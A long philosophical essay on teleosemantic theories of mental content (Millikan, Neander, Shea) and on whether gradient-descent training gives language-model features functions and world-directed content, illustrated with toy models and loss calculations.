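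Papineau explains the alarm calls of vervet monkeys in much the same way. The monkeys run up trees at the call for leopards, look up at the call for eagles and look down at the call for snakes. Each call is true when the monkeys' response to it would help them survive.

### Why the content is distal

In a frog, the consumer is the machinery that shoots out the tongue. Its function is to feed the frog, and past tongue strikes fed frogs when there was food where the tongue landed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this seems to solve the distality problem because neither retinal images nor the light reflected from prey can feed a frog.

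One might object that light and a retinal image were also present whenever an ancestral frog caught a fly by sight. But they did not help the tongue in the way that the food did. If the cells fire and there is food where the tongue will land, the frog is equally likely to get a meal whatever made the cells fire, and so

Pr(meal | firing, food, retinal pattern) = Pr(meal | firing, food).

If the pattern is present without the food, the frog doesn't eat. Once we know about the food, the retinal state makes no further difference to whether the frog eats. Roche and Sober's result about beliefs was the reverse, since the dog makes no further difference to whether the belief occurs once we know the retinal state. Millikan's theory favours the far end of the chain because it starts from the success of behaviour, whereas a theory that starts from a state's causes favours the near end unless it adds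 something like Neander's distality principle.

Her theory also implies that Dretske's bacterium represents the direction of low oxygen, because following the magnetic field helped past bacteria by leading them to places with little oxygen. *Millikan and Her Critics* includes this representation among her simple cases. A bacterium that a bar magnet leads upwards therefore misrepresents the direction of low oxygen. This is so even though the lack of oxygen never moved the magnetosomes, and even though the bacterium has no constancy mechanism and can't learn new signs.

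### Truth by accident

Neander defended response functions in *Millikan and Her Critics* (2013), and Millikan's reply went beyond her older claim that functions are always effects. She described someone who infers from mistaken evidence that the philosopher Dan Dennett is in the next room, and by coincidence he is. The belief carries no natural information about Dennett, because his presence played no part in producing it. But it is as useful as a well-founded belief, since anyone who goes next door to talk to Dennett will find him.

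The same could happen to a toad. If an electrode sets off its cells just as a worm crawls within reach, the toad lunges and eats the worm. Millikan concludes that selection favoured producers for making true representations rather than for making them in a particular way. She thinks informational teleosemantics can't be quite right, because a theory of content must also explain how representations can "be true despite having been arrived at through accident or malfunction".

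Neander's theory allows for accidental truth. On CT, the firing is true if a small elongated thing is moving there, even if an electrode set off the cells. The visual system has not performed its response function in that case, but the content doesn't depend on whether it has. Millikan's argument is a stronger objection to the simple form of Dretske's account, on which a belief is false because a state has failed to indicate what it should, because the belief about Dennett is true even though it fails to indicate anything about him.

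Neander could also question the claim about selection. Suppose that prey is within reach at 10 of every 100 moments. If a toad's cells fire at 10 random moments, prey will be within reach at about one of them. If the cells respond to the look of prey, it might be within reach at eight of the 10. A lucky firing feeds a toad as well as any other, but toads whose cells respond to something will get far more to eat. In *Millikan and Her Critics*, Neander compares this with waiting for friends to phone, when we do better to pick up the phone when it rings than at random. She concedes that selection cannot distinguish between two mechanisms with the same effect on fitness. This concession would help Millikan only if ancestral toads had had an equally good way of finding prey without responding to anything.

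Millikan could then point out that responding was useful because it made the cells fire when there was food, so the response was a means and the match with food was the end. Neander's own distality principle gives ends priority over means, which would make food the content. She avoids this conclusion only because CT has already excluded food, to which the visual system is not sensitive. The accidental-truth argument therefore doesn't refute CT, and Millikan and Neander still disagree about whether a system can represent something it cannot respond to.

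### Uninfected food with no crow nearby

Many things have to be true for a consumer to succeed, but most of them do not seem to be part of the content. A beaver that dives for cover needs oxygen as well as a reason to dive, but a splash does not represent oxygen. *Millikan and Her Critics* explains this with the mapping rule. The time and place of a splash vary with the time and place of danger, not with anything to do with oxygen.

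Shea doubts that the time of a simple sign is part of the sign, because the animals that use such signs react the same way whenever one occurs. But Millikan's defenders don't have to settle this. According to the Stanford entry, Shea and Bergman have both proposed counting only conditions that are specific to the sign, meaning conditions that the consumer does not need, and that do not Normally obtain, when the sign is absent. Oxygen is there whether or not a beaver splashes, so this rule excludes it.

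Infected flies are a harder case. A frog could be killed by eating an infected fly, or by a nearby crow. Neander argued in 1995 that, on Millikan's theory, the frog's state must therefore represent food that is not infected, with no crow nearby, and so on. The rule about specific conditions excludes the absence of crows from the content, since crows are usually absent whether or not the frog's cells fire, but it does not exclude the absence of infection, because uninfected food is usually absent when the cells are silent.

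Millikan replies that the producer, the frog's visual system, could have the function of making states that map onto uninfected food only if it were sensitive to something that carried information about infection, and it is not.

This reply seems to exclude too much. Suppose that the sight of a small dark moving thing raises the probability of food from 1% to 80%, and that 5% of the food is infected. The probability of uninfected food then rises from 0.95% to 76%, which is also an eightyfold increase. So if carrying information means raising a probability, the frog's input carries information about uninfected food as well as food. If it means telling one thing from another, the input carries information about neither, because the frog can't distinguish healthy flies from infected ones or flies from moving pellets. On that second reading, the content would no longer be food, and Millikan would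 have to accept something close to Neander's view of the frog. The Stanford entry raises the question of whether the reply departs from Millikan's original theory, and notes that Martínez has criticised it.

Millikan had a better answer available. According to Shea, her theory uses the *least detailed* Normal explanation of how a type of behaviour succeeded. The tongue fed the frog because there was food where it landed. No infection or crow cancelled the benefit either, but causal explanations don't usually list everything that failed to interfere. This answer depends on a view about how much detail an explanation should contain, and Martínez complained that Neander's theory relies on similar judgements about causal relevance. But the judgement is fairly safe here, because a list of absent dangers would be endless and wouldn't help explain how frogs feed themselves.

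### Predators, sunsets and storms

Being food is a property of the object that sets off the frog's cells, but Millikan's theory can also give a state a content that plays no part in causing it. Pietroski meant to show this with imaginary creatures called kimu. Their brain state B draws them uphill towards the red of the sun, but selection preserves it only because it keeps them away from their predators, the snorf, which hunt in the valley. On Millikan's theory, B therefore represents the way ahead as free of snorf, and nothing in a kimu's brain represents red.

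Pietroski finds this implausible, since a kimu may never have met a snorf. If someone planted a red flag among a crowd of snorf, the kimu would eagerly join them. But both views of B predict this behavior. On Pietroski's view, the kimu go to the flag because they want to see something red, whereas on Millikan's they go because B falsely represents the direction of the flag as safe.

Millikan accepts the result and argues that a state can represent properties that do not cause it. She asks how a tortoise could otherwise think that there is chow in a certain direction, since nobody can see that something is nutritious. Carolyn Price defends her by arguing that avoiding snorf is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing red. One could answer that wanting to see red is reason enough, or that scientists who explain perception are not trying to make an animal's behaviour look reasonable.

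In 2013 Millikan added a more persuasive defence, that the story sounds wrong partly because it attributes the content of a state inside the kimu to the whole animal. Saying that a kimu *thinks* the hill is free of snorf suggests that it knows what snorf are, but saying only that one of its brain states did its job when the hill was free of snorf does not. The distinction weakens Pietroski's objection, but it doesn't give a positive reason to prefer *free of snorf* to *red*.

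Peter Godfrey-Smith describes a more general type of case. A producer makes a sign in response to X, but the consumer benefits only because of Y, and X and Y occur together because they have a common cause. Millikan's theory implies that the sign represents Y, however far Y is beyond what the producer can track. She answers that this is often the right result, since beliefs about the future have the same structure, as when someone reads a barometer and comes to believe that a storm is coming.

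The example shows that a state can represent something that did not cause it, so no general rule can exclude such contents. But a person who reads a barometer has also seen and heard storms, and can use the same concept each time. A kimu has no other way of detecting snorf or their absence, so it is less clear that benefit alone can give B such a remote content.

Withrington keeps Millikan's emphasis on benefit but adds a condition adapted from Neander: a signal can represent only something that normally helps to cause the sender to produce it. A beaver's splash meets this condition for representing predators, because they cause beavers to slap the water. The absence of snorf doesn't cause B, so B cannot represent it. The condition limits how distant a content can be, but it also prevents simple signals from ever representing the future, even though the clock in mouse-ear cress seems to represent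 the coming sunrise. Whether the toad's state can represent food depends on what we count as the cause, since the worm is food and causes the firing, but its being nutritious does not.

### Shea's varitel semantics

We can easily tell which beavers are producing a signal and which are using it, but a brain is much harder to divide in this way. Godfrey-Smith discusses psychological research on the internal maps that rats use to find their way. This research suggests that the rat has no separate consumer that reads the map. Millikan accepts this and allows producers and consumers to share parts.

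Shea thinks the difficulty is more basic, because the brain may have no subsystem that takes in all the representations and puts out behaviour. Brain areas send signals forwards, backwards and sideways, and some connections bypass whole stages. We could treat each stage as the consumer of the one before, much as we might treat a language model's prediction head as the consumer of its features. But most stages in a brain output another representation. If a stage succeeds only when that output is correct, we have used one representation's content to explain another's, and the account may be circular.

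*Varitel semantics*, Shea's own theory, relies on what the whole system achieves. An outcome is *robust* if the system can produce it from a range of inputs and in a range of external conditions. It is *stabilised* if its past effects help explain why the system still tends to produce it. These effects may have worked through natural selection, learning from feedback or the individual organism's survival. An outcome that is both robust and stabilised is one of the system's *task functions*.

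Shea uses two imaginary systems that arise by chance to explain why robustness is not enough. Catcher reliably catches moving objects. Misser reliably reaches slightly to one side, so the objects glance off the edge of its hand. A small change to its internal workings would turn Catcher into Misser. If only robustness mattered, the altered Catcher would be succeeding at a new task. To say that it is now getting the objects' paths wrong, we need a history in which catching them benefited it. A short history with a little learning is enough.

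The system must also achieve its task functions through internal states that stand in useful relations to the world. Some of these relations are correlations, and others are structural correspondences, as when relations between cells in a rat's brain mirror the distances between places. The name "varitel" refers partly to this variety. When the relation is a correlation, a state R represents the condition C if R's correlation with C gives an *unmediated* explanation of how the system performs its task functions.

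In the frog, R might be the firing of a cell that sends the tongue to one particular place. The task function is to catch a fly at that place. R's correlation with flies there directly explains how the frog catches them. R also correlates with a pattern on the retina, and probably more closely, but that correlation explains the catch only if we add that the pattern correlates with flies. The retinal explanation is therefore mediated, so R represents something at the fly's location.

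Shea suggests testing such claims by looking for the correlation whose changes in strength most affect how well the system performs. In the example of the data-processing inequality, the toad's firing matched the retinal pattern 90% of the time and the worm-like object 82% of the time. If the link from object to retina fails 40% of the time instead of 10%, the firing still matches the pattern 90% of the time, but it matches the object only 58% of the time, and the toad wastes many more lunges. If the link from retina to cells becomes less reliable, both figures fall, and the toad again does worse. In both cases, the toad's success varies with the firing's correlation with the object, even though that correlation is the weaker one. The inequality is therefore no threat to Shea, who does not claim that a state represents whatever it correlates with most strongly.

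On this view, how distal the content is depends on how distal the outcome is. If a system's only task were to keep blood glucose steady, its states would represent glucose, if they represented anything, and not the meals it came from.

Shea's choice between properties is less exact. Being small and black did not nourish any frogs, so he rules out *small black thing*. He can't decide between *fly* and *flying nutritious object*, because they explain the frog's success equally well, so he calls the content "flyish". He thinks we should expect this much indeterminacy in such a simple system. A more complex visual system, whose states feed into many kinds of behaviour, can represent size and shape on the way to recognising a fly.

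Shea also rejects the proposals by Martínez and Artiga that an animal represents whatever explains why its cues occur together. Imagine a rainforest frog that lays its eggs in small pools, nearly all of them inside pitcher plants. The plants explain why the sights and smells that guide the frog go together. But the frog would spawn just as successfully in a pool without a plant, so Shea concludes that it represents water.

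Like Millikan, Shea does not require a representation's content to be among its causes. If prey tended to land wherever a patch of light had just appeared, a state that responded to the light could represent the prey. He accepts that the kimu, if they are simple enough, represent the direction free of snorf, and he gives little weight to intuitions about such cases.

Shea differs from Millikan in requiring the state to carry information about what it represents. In 2007 he argued that, without this requirement, her theory could not show why an animal's representations explain its success. Millikan replied that the truth of the representations explains the success without any appeal to natural information. Shea's requirement lets us check a claim about content by measuring a correlation, but it doesn't exclude the content "uninfected fly", since the frog's state correlates with uninfected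 food too. To exclude it, Shea has to rely on a principle also available to Millikan, that good explanations leave out the absence of things that might have interfered.

### Four accounts of the toad

All four theories imply that the toad's firing represents something at a particular place outside the toad. Schulte's entry rests on the assumption that a constancy mechanism produces the firing, and Shea's entry applies his account of the frog to the toad.

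| Theory | What the firing means | When it is in error |
|---|---|---|
| Neander | A small elongated thing is moving along its axis there | When no such thing is there, as when the damaged circuit fires at a stripe moving broadside |
| Schulte | An elongated object of a certain real size is moving along its axis there | When nothing of that size and shape is moving that way, as when a large distant object sets off the cells as a small near one would |
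| Millikan | There is food there | When nothing there is food, as with a cardboard strip or a distasteful red earthworm |
| Shea | There is prey there, which could mean a certain kind of animal or a nutritious object | When nothing there is prey in either sense, as with a cardboard strip; a distasteful red earthworm has no definite answer |

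## Whether gradient descent selects features for what they track

All four theories require a representation to have a history. The toad's cells represent something only because their firing, or the lunges that followed it, helped toads in the past. A neural network has a training history rather than ancestors. During training, an automatic procedure called gradient descent repeatedly changed the network's weights to lower the loss. If that procedure is a kind of selection, the network's features may have functions too, and the distality problem arises for them as it does for the toad's cells.

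### Sober's toy

Elliott Sober illustrated his distinction between selection for and selection of with his young son's toy. A closed cylinder contains a stack of discs with holes that get smaller from top to bottom. When the child shakes the cylinder, each ball drops until it meets a disc whose holes are too small for it. *From Toys to Games* describes the balls as differing in colour as well as size. If all the smallest balls are green, shaking brings about selection *of* green balls, since those end up at the bottom, but selection *for* smallness. A small ball painted red would still reach the bottom, whereas a large green ball would not.

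Size makes the difference because the discs respond to size, not colour. To apply the distinction to a network, we have to find out what gradient descent responds to.

### What the update responds to

The computer scientist Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, writes the basic step of gradient descent as

s → s − η∇L.

Here s is the full list of weights, L is the loss, and η is the learning rate, a small positive number that controls the size of the step. The gradient ∇L contains one slope for each weight, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight alone increased slightly. Because the procedure subtracts the slope, each weight moves in the direction that would lower the loss. The usual version, stochastic gradient descent, computes the slopes from a fresh random sample of training examples at each step.

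Consider a single connection with weight w, which runs from a feature with activation a to an output. Let e be the amount by which the output fell short of its target on some example, and let the loss be half the square of e. The step then changes the weight by

Δw = η × e × a.

The formula contains the error e and the activation a, but nothing about what caused the activation. A worm, a picture of a worm and the word "worm" would all lead to the same change if they produced the same two numbers. So if two hypotheses about what a feature tracks imply the same a and e for every training example, they also imply the same course of training, and we can't use the training to decide between them. Martínez's fitness totals for the toad were likewise the same under either label.

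### One network and no population

In the textbook sense, natural selection needs many individuals that reproduce at different rates. Ordinary training adjusts one network, which doesn't reproduce at all.

A trait may not need to be reproduced to have a function. Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, holds that "differential retention is enough", so a trait can get its function from having helped its bearer to last while others disappeared. But he still requires a population, which Garson (2024), in *Functions and Populations*, takes to be a collection of individuals that affect one another's chances of persisting or reproducing. A lone network is not a population in this sense, though its connections might be. When one connection reduces the error e, it also reduces the change that the next step makes to every other connection feeding the same output. Garson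 counts similar competition among connections in the brain as selection. But a network's connections seldom disappear. They take on new values, so applying Garson's theory requires saying that training retains or discards values, or patterns of values, and these are odd things to call individuals.

On Arthur's account, *cumulative selection* doesn't require a population. It occurs whenever a system's features vary at random, some of its states last longer than others, and each state lasts about as long as the states just before it. His main illustration adapts Neander's 1995 lottery, in which a ticket must match seven numbers, each from 1 to 30. Someone who redraws all seven every time needs about 22 billion draws on average. Someone who keeps each matching number and redraws only the rest needs fewer than 80, using one ticket that is never copied. Arthur thinks stochastic gradient descent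 meets his conditions. The random samples of training data make the weights vary, the weights change less as the loss approaches its minimum, and the small learning rate keeps each state close to the one before.

The idea that selection extends beyond biology goes back at least to *The Nature of Selection* (Price 1995), written around 1971, which called for a single theory of chemical, sociological and genetic selection. But the paper does not explain how a state can be wrong, and its definition of selection is too broad for teleosemantics because it covers things that merely persist. If a weight has no effect on the loss, the gradient for that weight is zero and gradient descent leaves it unchanged, so the weight persists without having done anything that could be its function.

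Gradient descent also differs from evolution in the source of its variation. Mutations occur whether or not they would be useful, and the environment then favours some of them. In training, the computer calculates which changes would help before making any. Arthur compares this to selective breeding and sees little harm in allowing it. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) instead treats the network's random initial weights as the variation, on which gradient descent acts as a "highly directed" form of selection. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) call the lack of random mutation the crucial difference from natural selection, but they don't think it matters to teleosemantics, because both processes create a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

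Their conclusion is plausible, but an etiological theory needs an item's past effects, rather than a goal, to explain why the item is there now. Gradient descent can meet this requirement, because the a in the formula is the feature's actual activation on an actual example. A strong connection is strong partly because the feature was active when more output was needed. This makes training more like conditioning than like mutation and survival. Philosophers such as Papineau and Dretske held that learning can confer functions long before anyone applied their theories to language models.

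Millikan holds that a new item can derive a function from the function of the mechanism that produced it. Roloff's *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* defends this idea as an alternative to Garson's theory of how the products of conditioning and of selection in the brain get their functions. On this view, a network's features could derive their functions from the training procedure. But engineers wrote that procedure, so its function may depend on their intentions, and a theory of this kind was supposed to avoid relying on intentions.

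In one respect, training is a better source of functions than evolution. Some philosophers of biology hold that natural selection is only a statistical summary of many births and deaths, not a cause. *Evolutionary Causation and Teleosemantics* (2023) argues on this basis that natural selection cannot support a theory of content. This objection does not apply to gradient descent, because a computer calculates each weight's effect on the loss and changes the weight accordingly.

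### Two cues that always agree

A small model shows how much this kind of selection can settle. It receives two cues, A and B, each of which is either 1 or −1, and its output is

output = w_A × A + w_B × B.

The target always equals A. In the first set of training data, B always equals A too. Both weights start at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1. On the first example the output is 0 and the error has size 1, so each weight rises to 0.1. The error then falls to 0.8 and each weight rises to 0.18. The weights keep rising together until they stop at 0.5 each, where they add up to 1 and the error is zero.

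Adding examples in which the cues differ changes the weights. With both weights at 0.5, the cues cancel out and the output is 0, although the target is 1 or −1. One such example moves the weights to 0.6 and 0.4, and each further one removes a fifth of the remaining error.

| Stage of training | Weight on A | Weight on B |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| After many examples in which the cues agree | 0.5 | 0.5 |
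| After ten examples in which they differ | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| After many more | 1 | 0 |

The final weights are the same whether the cues differ in half the examples or in one in a hundred, but training takes longer the rarer these examples are.

While the cues agreed, training did not favour a response to A over a response to B, even though whoever made the data took the targets from A. Unequal final weights would not have shown otherwise. If w_A had started at 0.4 and w_B at 0, they would have ended at 0.7 and 0.3, but the difference would have been left over from the start, because examples in which the cues agree always change both weights by the same amount. Training can favour one cue over another only if the data distinguish them, and natural selection had the same limit in Fodor's frog example.

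### When one cue causes the other

Cues A and B reach the model by separate connections, so training can strengthen one connection and weaken the other. A distal cause and a proximal cause in the same chain don't have separate connections to the model. For example, a model that receives weather reports has a connection for the report but none for the rain.

Suppose that it rains on half of all days and that a report is right 90% of the time. Write 1 for rain and −1 for no rain, and do the same for the report. The model multiplies the report by a weight w. If the target is the report itself, w ends at 1. If the target is the actual weather, w settles at around 0.8, since the best weight is the average product of weather and report:

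0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8.

These data do distinguish rain from reports, because the reports are wrong on one day in ten. But training only makes the model rely on the report a little less, and can't make it rely on the rain instead.

The weight is there for a different reason under each target. If the reports became random, a model with the weather as its target would lose the weight, whereas a model with the report as its target would keep it at 1. So when the target is the weather, responding to reports helps only as a means of tracking the weather, which is the order of means and ends that Neander's distality principle requires. The lesson of the two cues therefore applies here in a weaker form. Data that separate a distal cause from a proximal one can give a feature the function of tracking the distal cause if the target follows that cause, but they can't make the feature respond to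 it directly. Pre-training meets this condition less obviously than the weather example does, because its target is more text.

With more than one report, training can also make a feature match each report less closely. If a network receives three independent reports of the same weather, each right 90% of the time, it does best by going with the majority. A feature that does this matches the weather on 97% of days and any single report on only 91%. It still matches one property of the input every time, namely what most of the reports say, even though it looks more like a detector of rain than of reports. Balthazar found a property like this behind every constancy mechanism, and better training would not remove it, because a network computes everything from its input.

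### Features that ride along

Colour did not help Sober's green balls reach the bottom. In biology, one gene can affect several traits, and *From Toys to Games* notes that such traits spread together even if only one helps the organism. Something similar can happen in a network if the weights that produce a useful feature also produce a useless one.

A feature can also outlast its usefulness. Suppose that cue B reaches the output of the small model through an intermediate unit that copies it. Once w_B has fallen to 0, the unit has no effect on the output. The slopes for the weights that feed the unit are then zero, because those weights affect the loss only through w_B, so the unit goes on copying B perfectly. Its history includes a useful period, since it lowered the loss while the cues agreed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes "modern history" versions of the etiological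 theory, due to Paul Griffiths and Peter Godfrey-Smith, on which only recent selection counts. On these versions the unit has lost its function, as an emu's vestigial wings have lost the function of flight, although it carries as much information about B as before. Many training procedures also shrink every weight slightly at each step, which would eventually remove the unit but not a by-product of weights that are still in use.

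This matters because researchers often look for features with a *probe*, a small separate classifier trained to read some fact from a network's activations. A probe on the leftover unit would recover B every time. Goldstein and Levinstein use Othello-GPT, a language model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, to raise a further worry. Probes could classify each square as black, white or empty from the model's activations, with an error rate of 1.7%. But the activations might have preserved only the list of moves, and the probe might have learned the rules in its own training and computed the board from that list. Or the model might have encoded the board without using it.

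Being able to decode information from a feature doesn't show that the feature has a function. Researchers can find out what the network uses now by changing the activations and seeing whether the output changes. An etiological function also requires that this use lowered the loss during training. It probably did in most cases, but probing can't establish that.

A model's activations can match the world because they match language. When a text-trained model processes colour words, words for similar colours tend to produce similar activations. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, warns that this correspondence may be a by-product. The activations might mirror how people use the words, and that usage might mirror the colours. If the match with usage explains the model's success, the match with the colours is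 a side effect, like the greenness of the small balls. Still, usage would not mirror colours unless people saw them. As with the rain, whether the colours are incidental or the reason the arrangement works depends on what the target follows.

### Functions from use

A feature's function might instead come from the people who make and use the system, rather than from its training history. AI systems are tools, and an ordinary tool gets its function from what somebody intends it to do. But engineers don't design the features of a neural network and often don't know that they exist. Hurshman (2024), in *Do opaque algorithms have functions?*, concludes that the components of such networks have no functions that derive from intentions, because the engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how the components work.

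*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a proposal for a 2026 conference, answers that the engineers don't need those beliefs. On its account, a whole system has the *deployment function* of doing whatever people design, deploy or use it to do. A component has the deployment function of doing F if it contributes to what the system is for by doing F. Its example is ancient Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans didn't know this, but they wanted concrete that would survive the sea, so the proposal holds that the minerals had the function of forming those structures.

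The example doesn't clearly favour intentions over history. If Roman builders kept using a recipe because their harbour walls lasted, the minerals' effects also help explain why later concrete contained them, which gives the minerals an etiological function. Eaton argues in *Artifacts and Their Functions* that all artefacts get their functions in roughly this way, rather than from their makers' intentions or their current use. AI companies similarly keep the models that serve their customers well and withdraw the others, so some apparent function from use may come from selection among whole models.

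The best argument for the proposal is that deployment functions suit researchers' purposes in making claims about content. Researchers usually want to predict failures or improve a model's performance on the tasks people give it now, which may differ from the training task. A chatbot that people use to answer factual questions has the function of answering them even if it learned only to predict text, and a component that fails to carry the information needed for a right answer misrepresents.

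The small model from before illustrates the advantage. Suppose it was trained only on data in which the cues agree, so both weights are 0.5, and people then use it to report A. When the cues differ, it outputs 0. Its training gives no reason to call this a failure to report A rather than a failure to report B, but its users' purpose does. However, if another company used an identical copy to report B, the same activations in the same circumstances would have a different content in that copy. It seems natural that a stone's function depends on whether an office uses it as a paperweight or a doorstop. The same dependence on use is harder to accept for content that is meant to explain how the model works, because the two copies work in exactly the same way.

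Deployment functions also don't solve the distality problem on their own. If people ask a chatbot about the weather in Paris, a feature may contribute to the answer by carrying information about the weather, which it does by carrying information about words in a report. The definition of a deployment function fits both descriptions. A further rule, such as Neander's distality principle, could select the weather, and people's purposes would help, since they normally ask about the weather and not about reports of it. But those purposes already have content, so the proposal can't replace informational teleosemantics as an account of where content comes from in the first place. This is no objection if the aim is only to explain the content of artificial systems, since that explanation can take the content of human minds for granted.

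### The same weights with another history

If functions depend on history, two networks with identical weights can differ in what their features represent. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) discusses Davidson's Swampman in connection with AI systems for this reason. The equivalent for a language model would be a file of random numbers that happened to match a trained model's weights, which is far less likely than winning Neander's lottery many times in a row. An ordinary copy is different because people copy a model for what the original can do, so the copy shares the original's history much as offspring share their ancestors'.

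The puzzle can also arise on a smaller scale, without a miracle, in two versions of the two-cue model called Taught and Lucky. Taught starts with both weights at 0, receives examples in which the cues differ, and ends with a weight of 1 on A and 0 on B. Lucky starts with those final weights by chance, and its training data contain only examples in which the cues agree. Its error is zero from the beginning, so its weights never change. After training, the two models give the same output for every input.

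On an etiological theory, Taught's connection from A has the function of passing on A and not B, because doing so lowered the loss. Lucky's connection has no such function, since training would also have left its weights unchanged if they had been swapped. The Stanford entry mentions a suggestion by Schwartz that a trait can keep its function through a period without variation as long as it is still useful. This would not give Lucky's connection a function, even if its weights survived training because they worked, since the connection had no earlier function to keep.

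Neander and Millikan accept that Swampman's states have no content, so they could accept this result too. The result is more awkward here because a researcher with both sets of weights but no record of the training could not tell the models apart. Biologists face a similar problem with extinct ancestors, but they can usually infer the history of an eye or a heart from its structure, since nothing so complex arises by luck. The same inference is reasonable for a large network as a whole. It is weaker for a preference between two cues, because that preference can be left over from the initial weights, as it was in the model that ended at 0.7 and 0.3.

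The same doubt arises about artefacts. Juvshik (2021), in *Artifacts and Mind-Dependence*, holds that something is an artefact of a certain kind only if someone intended to make it as one and succeeded, so a chair-shaped object that formed by accident in a swamp would not be a chair. Deployment functions are less restrictive because they depend on use as well as design. Once people relied on Lucky to report A, its connection from A would have the function of passing on A, whatever had happened in training.

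## What next-token prediction requires of a feature

During pre-training, the target is always the next piece of text. Such training can give a feature the function of tracking the world only if something about the world helps explain why the feature lowered the loss. Millikan's theory suits this case because it defines a representation's content by what its consumer needed to succeed.

### The consumers of a feature

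As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, a language model first turns each token into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that carries information about that token alone. At each layer, self-attention updates each list with information from the lists for earlier tokens. After a few layers, the list for the last word of "the capital of Australia is" can carry information about Australia. The model predicts the next token from the final list for the last token.

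A feature therefore has several consumers. Later layers use it to compute further features, for the same token and for later ones, and the prediction head uses whatever features are present at the end. The circularity that worried Shea about the brain doesn't arise here, because the chain of consumers ends with the prediction head, and the loss scores the head's probabilities directly against the text. We can define the head's success without mentioning the content of any feature, and then say that an earlier layer succeeds when its output helps the head.

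### Canberra or Sydney

The usual score, the cross-entropy loss, is

loss = −log₂ p(next token),

where p(next token) is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half costs one bit, a quarter costs two bits, and certainty in the right token costs nothing.

Suppose that many training texts contain the words "the capital of Australia is", and that 60% of them continue with "Canberra" and 40% with "Sydney". If the model gives Canberra the probability p and Sydney the rest, its average loss is

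−0.6 log₂ p − 0.4 log₂ (1 − p).

The average loss is lowest when p is 0.6, at about 0.97 bits. A model that gives Canberra 99% would do better on a geography test, but its average training loss would be about 2.67 bits, because its loss is 6.64 bits on every text with "Sydney".

Gradient descent would bring the second model back to 60%. The head gives each token a score before it produces probabilities. Each text that contains "Canberra" raises the score for Canberra in proportion to 1 − p, and each text that contains "Sydney" lowers it in proportion to p. The table adds up these changes over ten typical texts.

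| Probability given to Canberra | Average loss (bits) | Upward push from six "Canberra" texts | Downward push from four "Sydney" texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 60% | 0.97 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 90% | 1.42 | 0.6 | 3.6 |
| 99% | 2.67 | 0.06 | 3.96 |

If the Australian parliament moved to Sydney and the texts did not change, 60% would still be the best answer. The best answer would change if writers corrected their mistake, even though nothing had changed in Australia.

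This is the reverse of the frog's case, where knowing about the food made the retinal pattern irrelevant. Once we know the model's output and the next token, the facts about Australia make no further difference to the loss:

Pr(low loss | output, next token, fact) = Pr(low loss | output, next token).

So the theory that gave the frog's state a distal content seems to imply that the model's features are about text. The next token doesn't cause the feature, which responds only to the tokens before it. For Neander, that would rule out the next token as the feature's content, but for Millikan it would not.

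Real texts also contain clues about who is writing. Suppose half of these sentences come from reference works, where 95% say "Canberra", and half from casual posts, where only 25% do. The overall share is still 60%. A model with a feature that separates the two kinds of text can give "Canberra" a probability of 95% in reference works and 25% in casual posts, which cuts its average loss from 0.97 bits to 0.55. In the casual posts, the feature lowers the loss by raising the probability of the false answer.

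### One fact behind many texts

The Canberra example involves only one sentence, but a fact usually affects many texts. Suppose 50 kinds of remark, such as complaints about a detour, reveal that a town's bridge is closed, and the closure affects the wording of 50 kinds of later remark, such as apologies for a late delivery. A model that linked each kind of clue directly to each kind of later remark would need 50 × 50 = 2,500 connections. With a single feature between them, it would need 50 + 50 = 100.

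No single next token explains why this feature is useful. It raises the probability of "late" in one text and "detour" in another, so describing its success in terms of tokens gives a long list joined by "or". The description "the bridge is closed" covers all the cases. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) applies similar reasoning to truth. Tracking truth is useful in many contexts, so the paper takes seriously the hypothesis that language models represent whether certain sentences are true.

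But the cases can be described equally well as ones in which the writer believes the bridge is closed. Someone who wrongly believes this will also complain about the detour. When belief and fact differ, people usually write what they believe, so training will usually favour a feature that follows the belief. Similarly, a feature that seems to follow truth might instead follow what careful writers agree on. If every reference work gives the same wrong birth date for a composer, a model gets a lower loss by predicting that date.

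Sometimes, though, a model needs the fact to predict what a writer will come to believe. Suppose a council announces in a message thread that a bridge is closed. A walker who missed the announcement writes at 11:50 that the bridge is open. At 12:30 she writes that she reached the river and then either "crossed" or "turned" back. Suppose also that walkers who find the bridge closed write "turned" 90% of the time, and those who find it open write "crossed" 90% of the time. A model that relies on her earlier belief gives "turned" only 10% and has an average loss of about 3.0 bits, compared with about 0.47 bits for a model that relies on the state of the bridge. By the time she writes the second message, the walker believes the bridge is closed, but only because it was closed.

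The same feature would be just as useful if the thread came from a novel and there were no real bridge. In both cases, the bridge is closed *in the situation that the text describes*. If the text is an accurate report, that situation is part of the actual world. People also use their ordinary concept of a bridge when they read novels, and nobody concludes that the concept isn't about bridges. But people have usually also seen and crossed bridges, whereas a model in pre-training has only texts.

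### Two conditions for representing the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask whether a language model's internal states can be about anything outside language, independently of how people interpret them. They take two conditions for this from teleosemantics. A state must carry information about something in the world through a suitable causal connection, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information.

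A thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller casts doubt on the first condition. Two English speakers on separate islands send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, then cuts the cable and sends its own replies. The replies may be convincing, but it seems wrong to say the octopus is referring to coconuts when it sends the signals for "coconut", since it has never come across one.

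Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that indirect connections are common in human thought too. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they have heard or read about it. Writers interact with the world, their experience shapes what they write, and what they write shapes the model.

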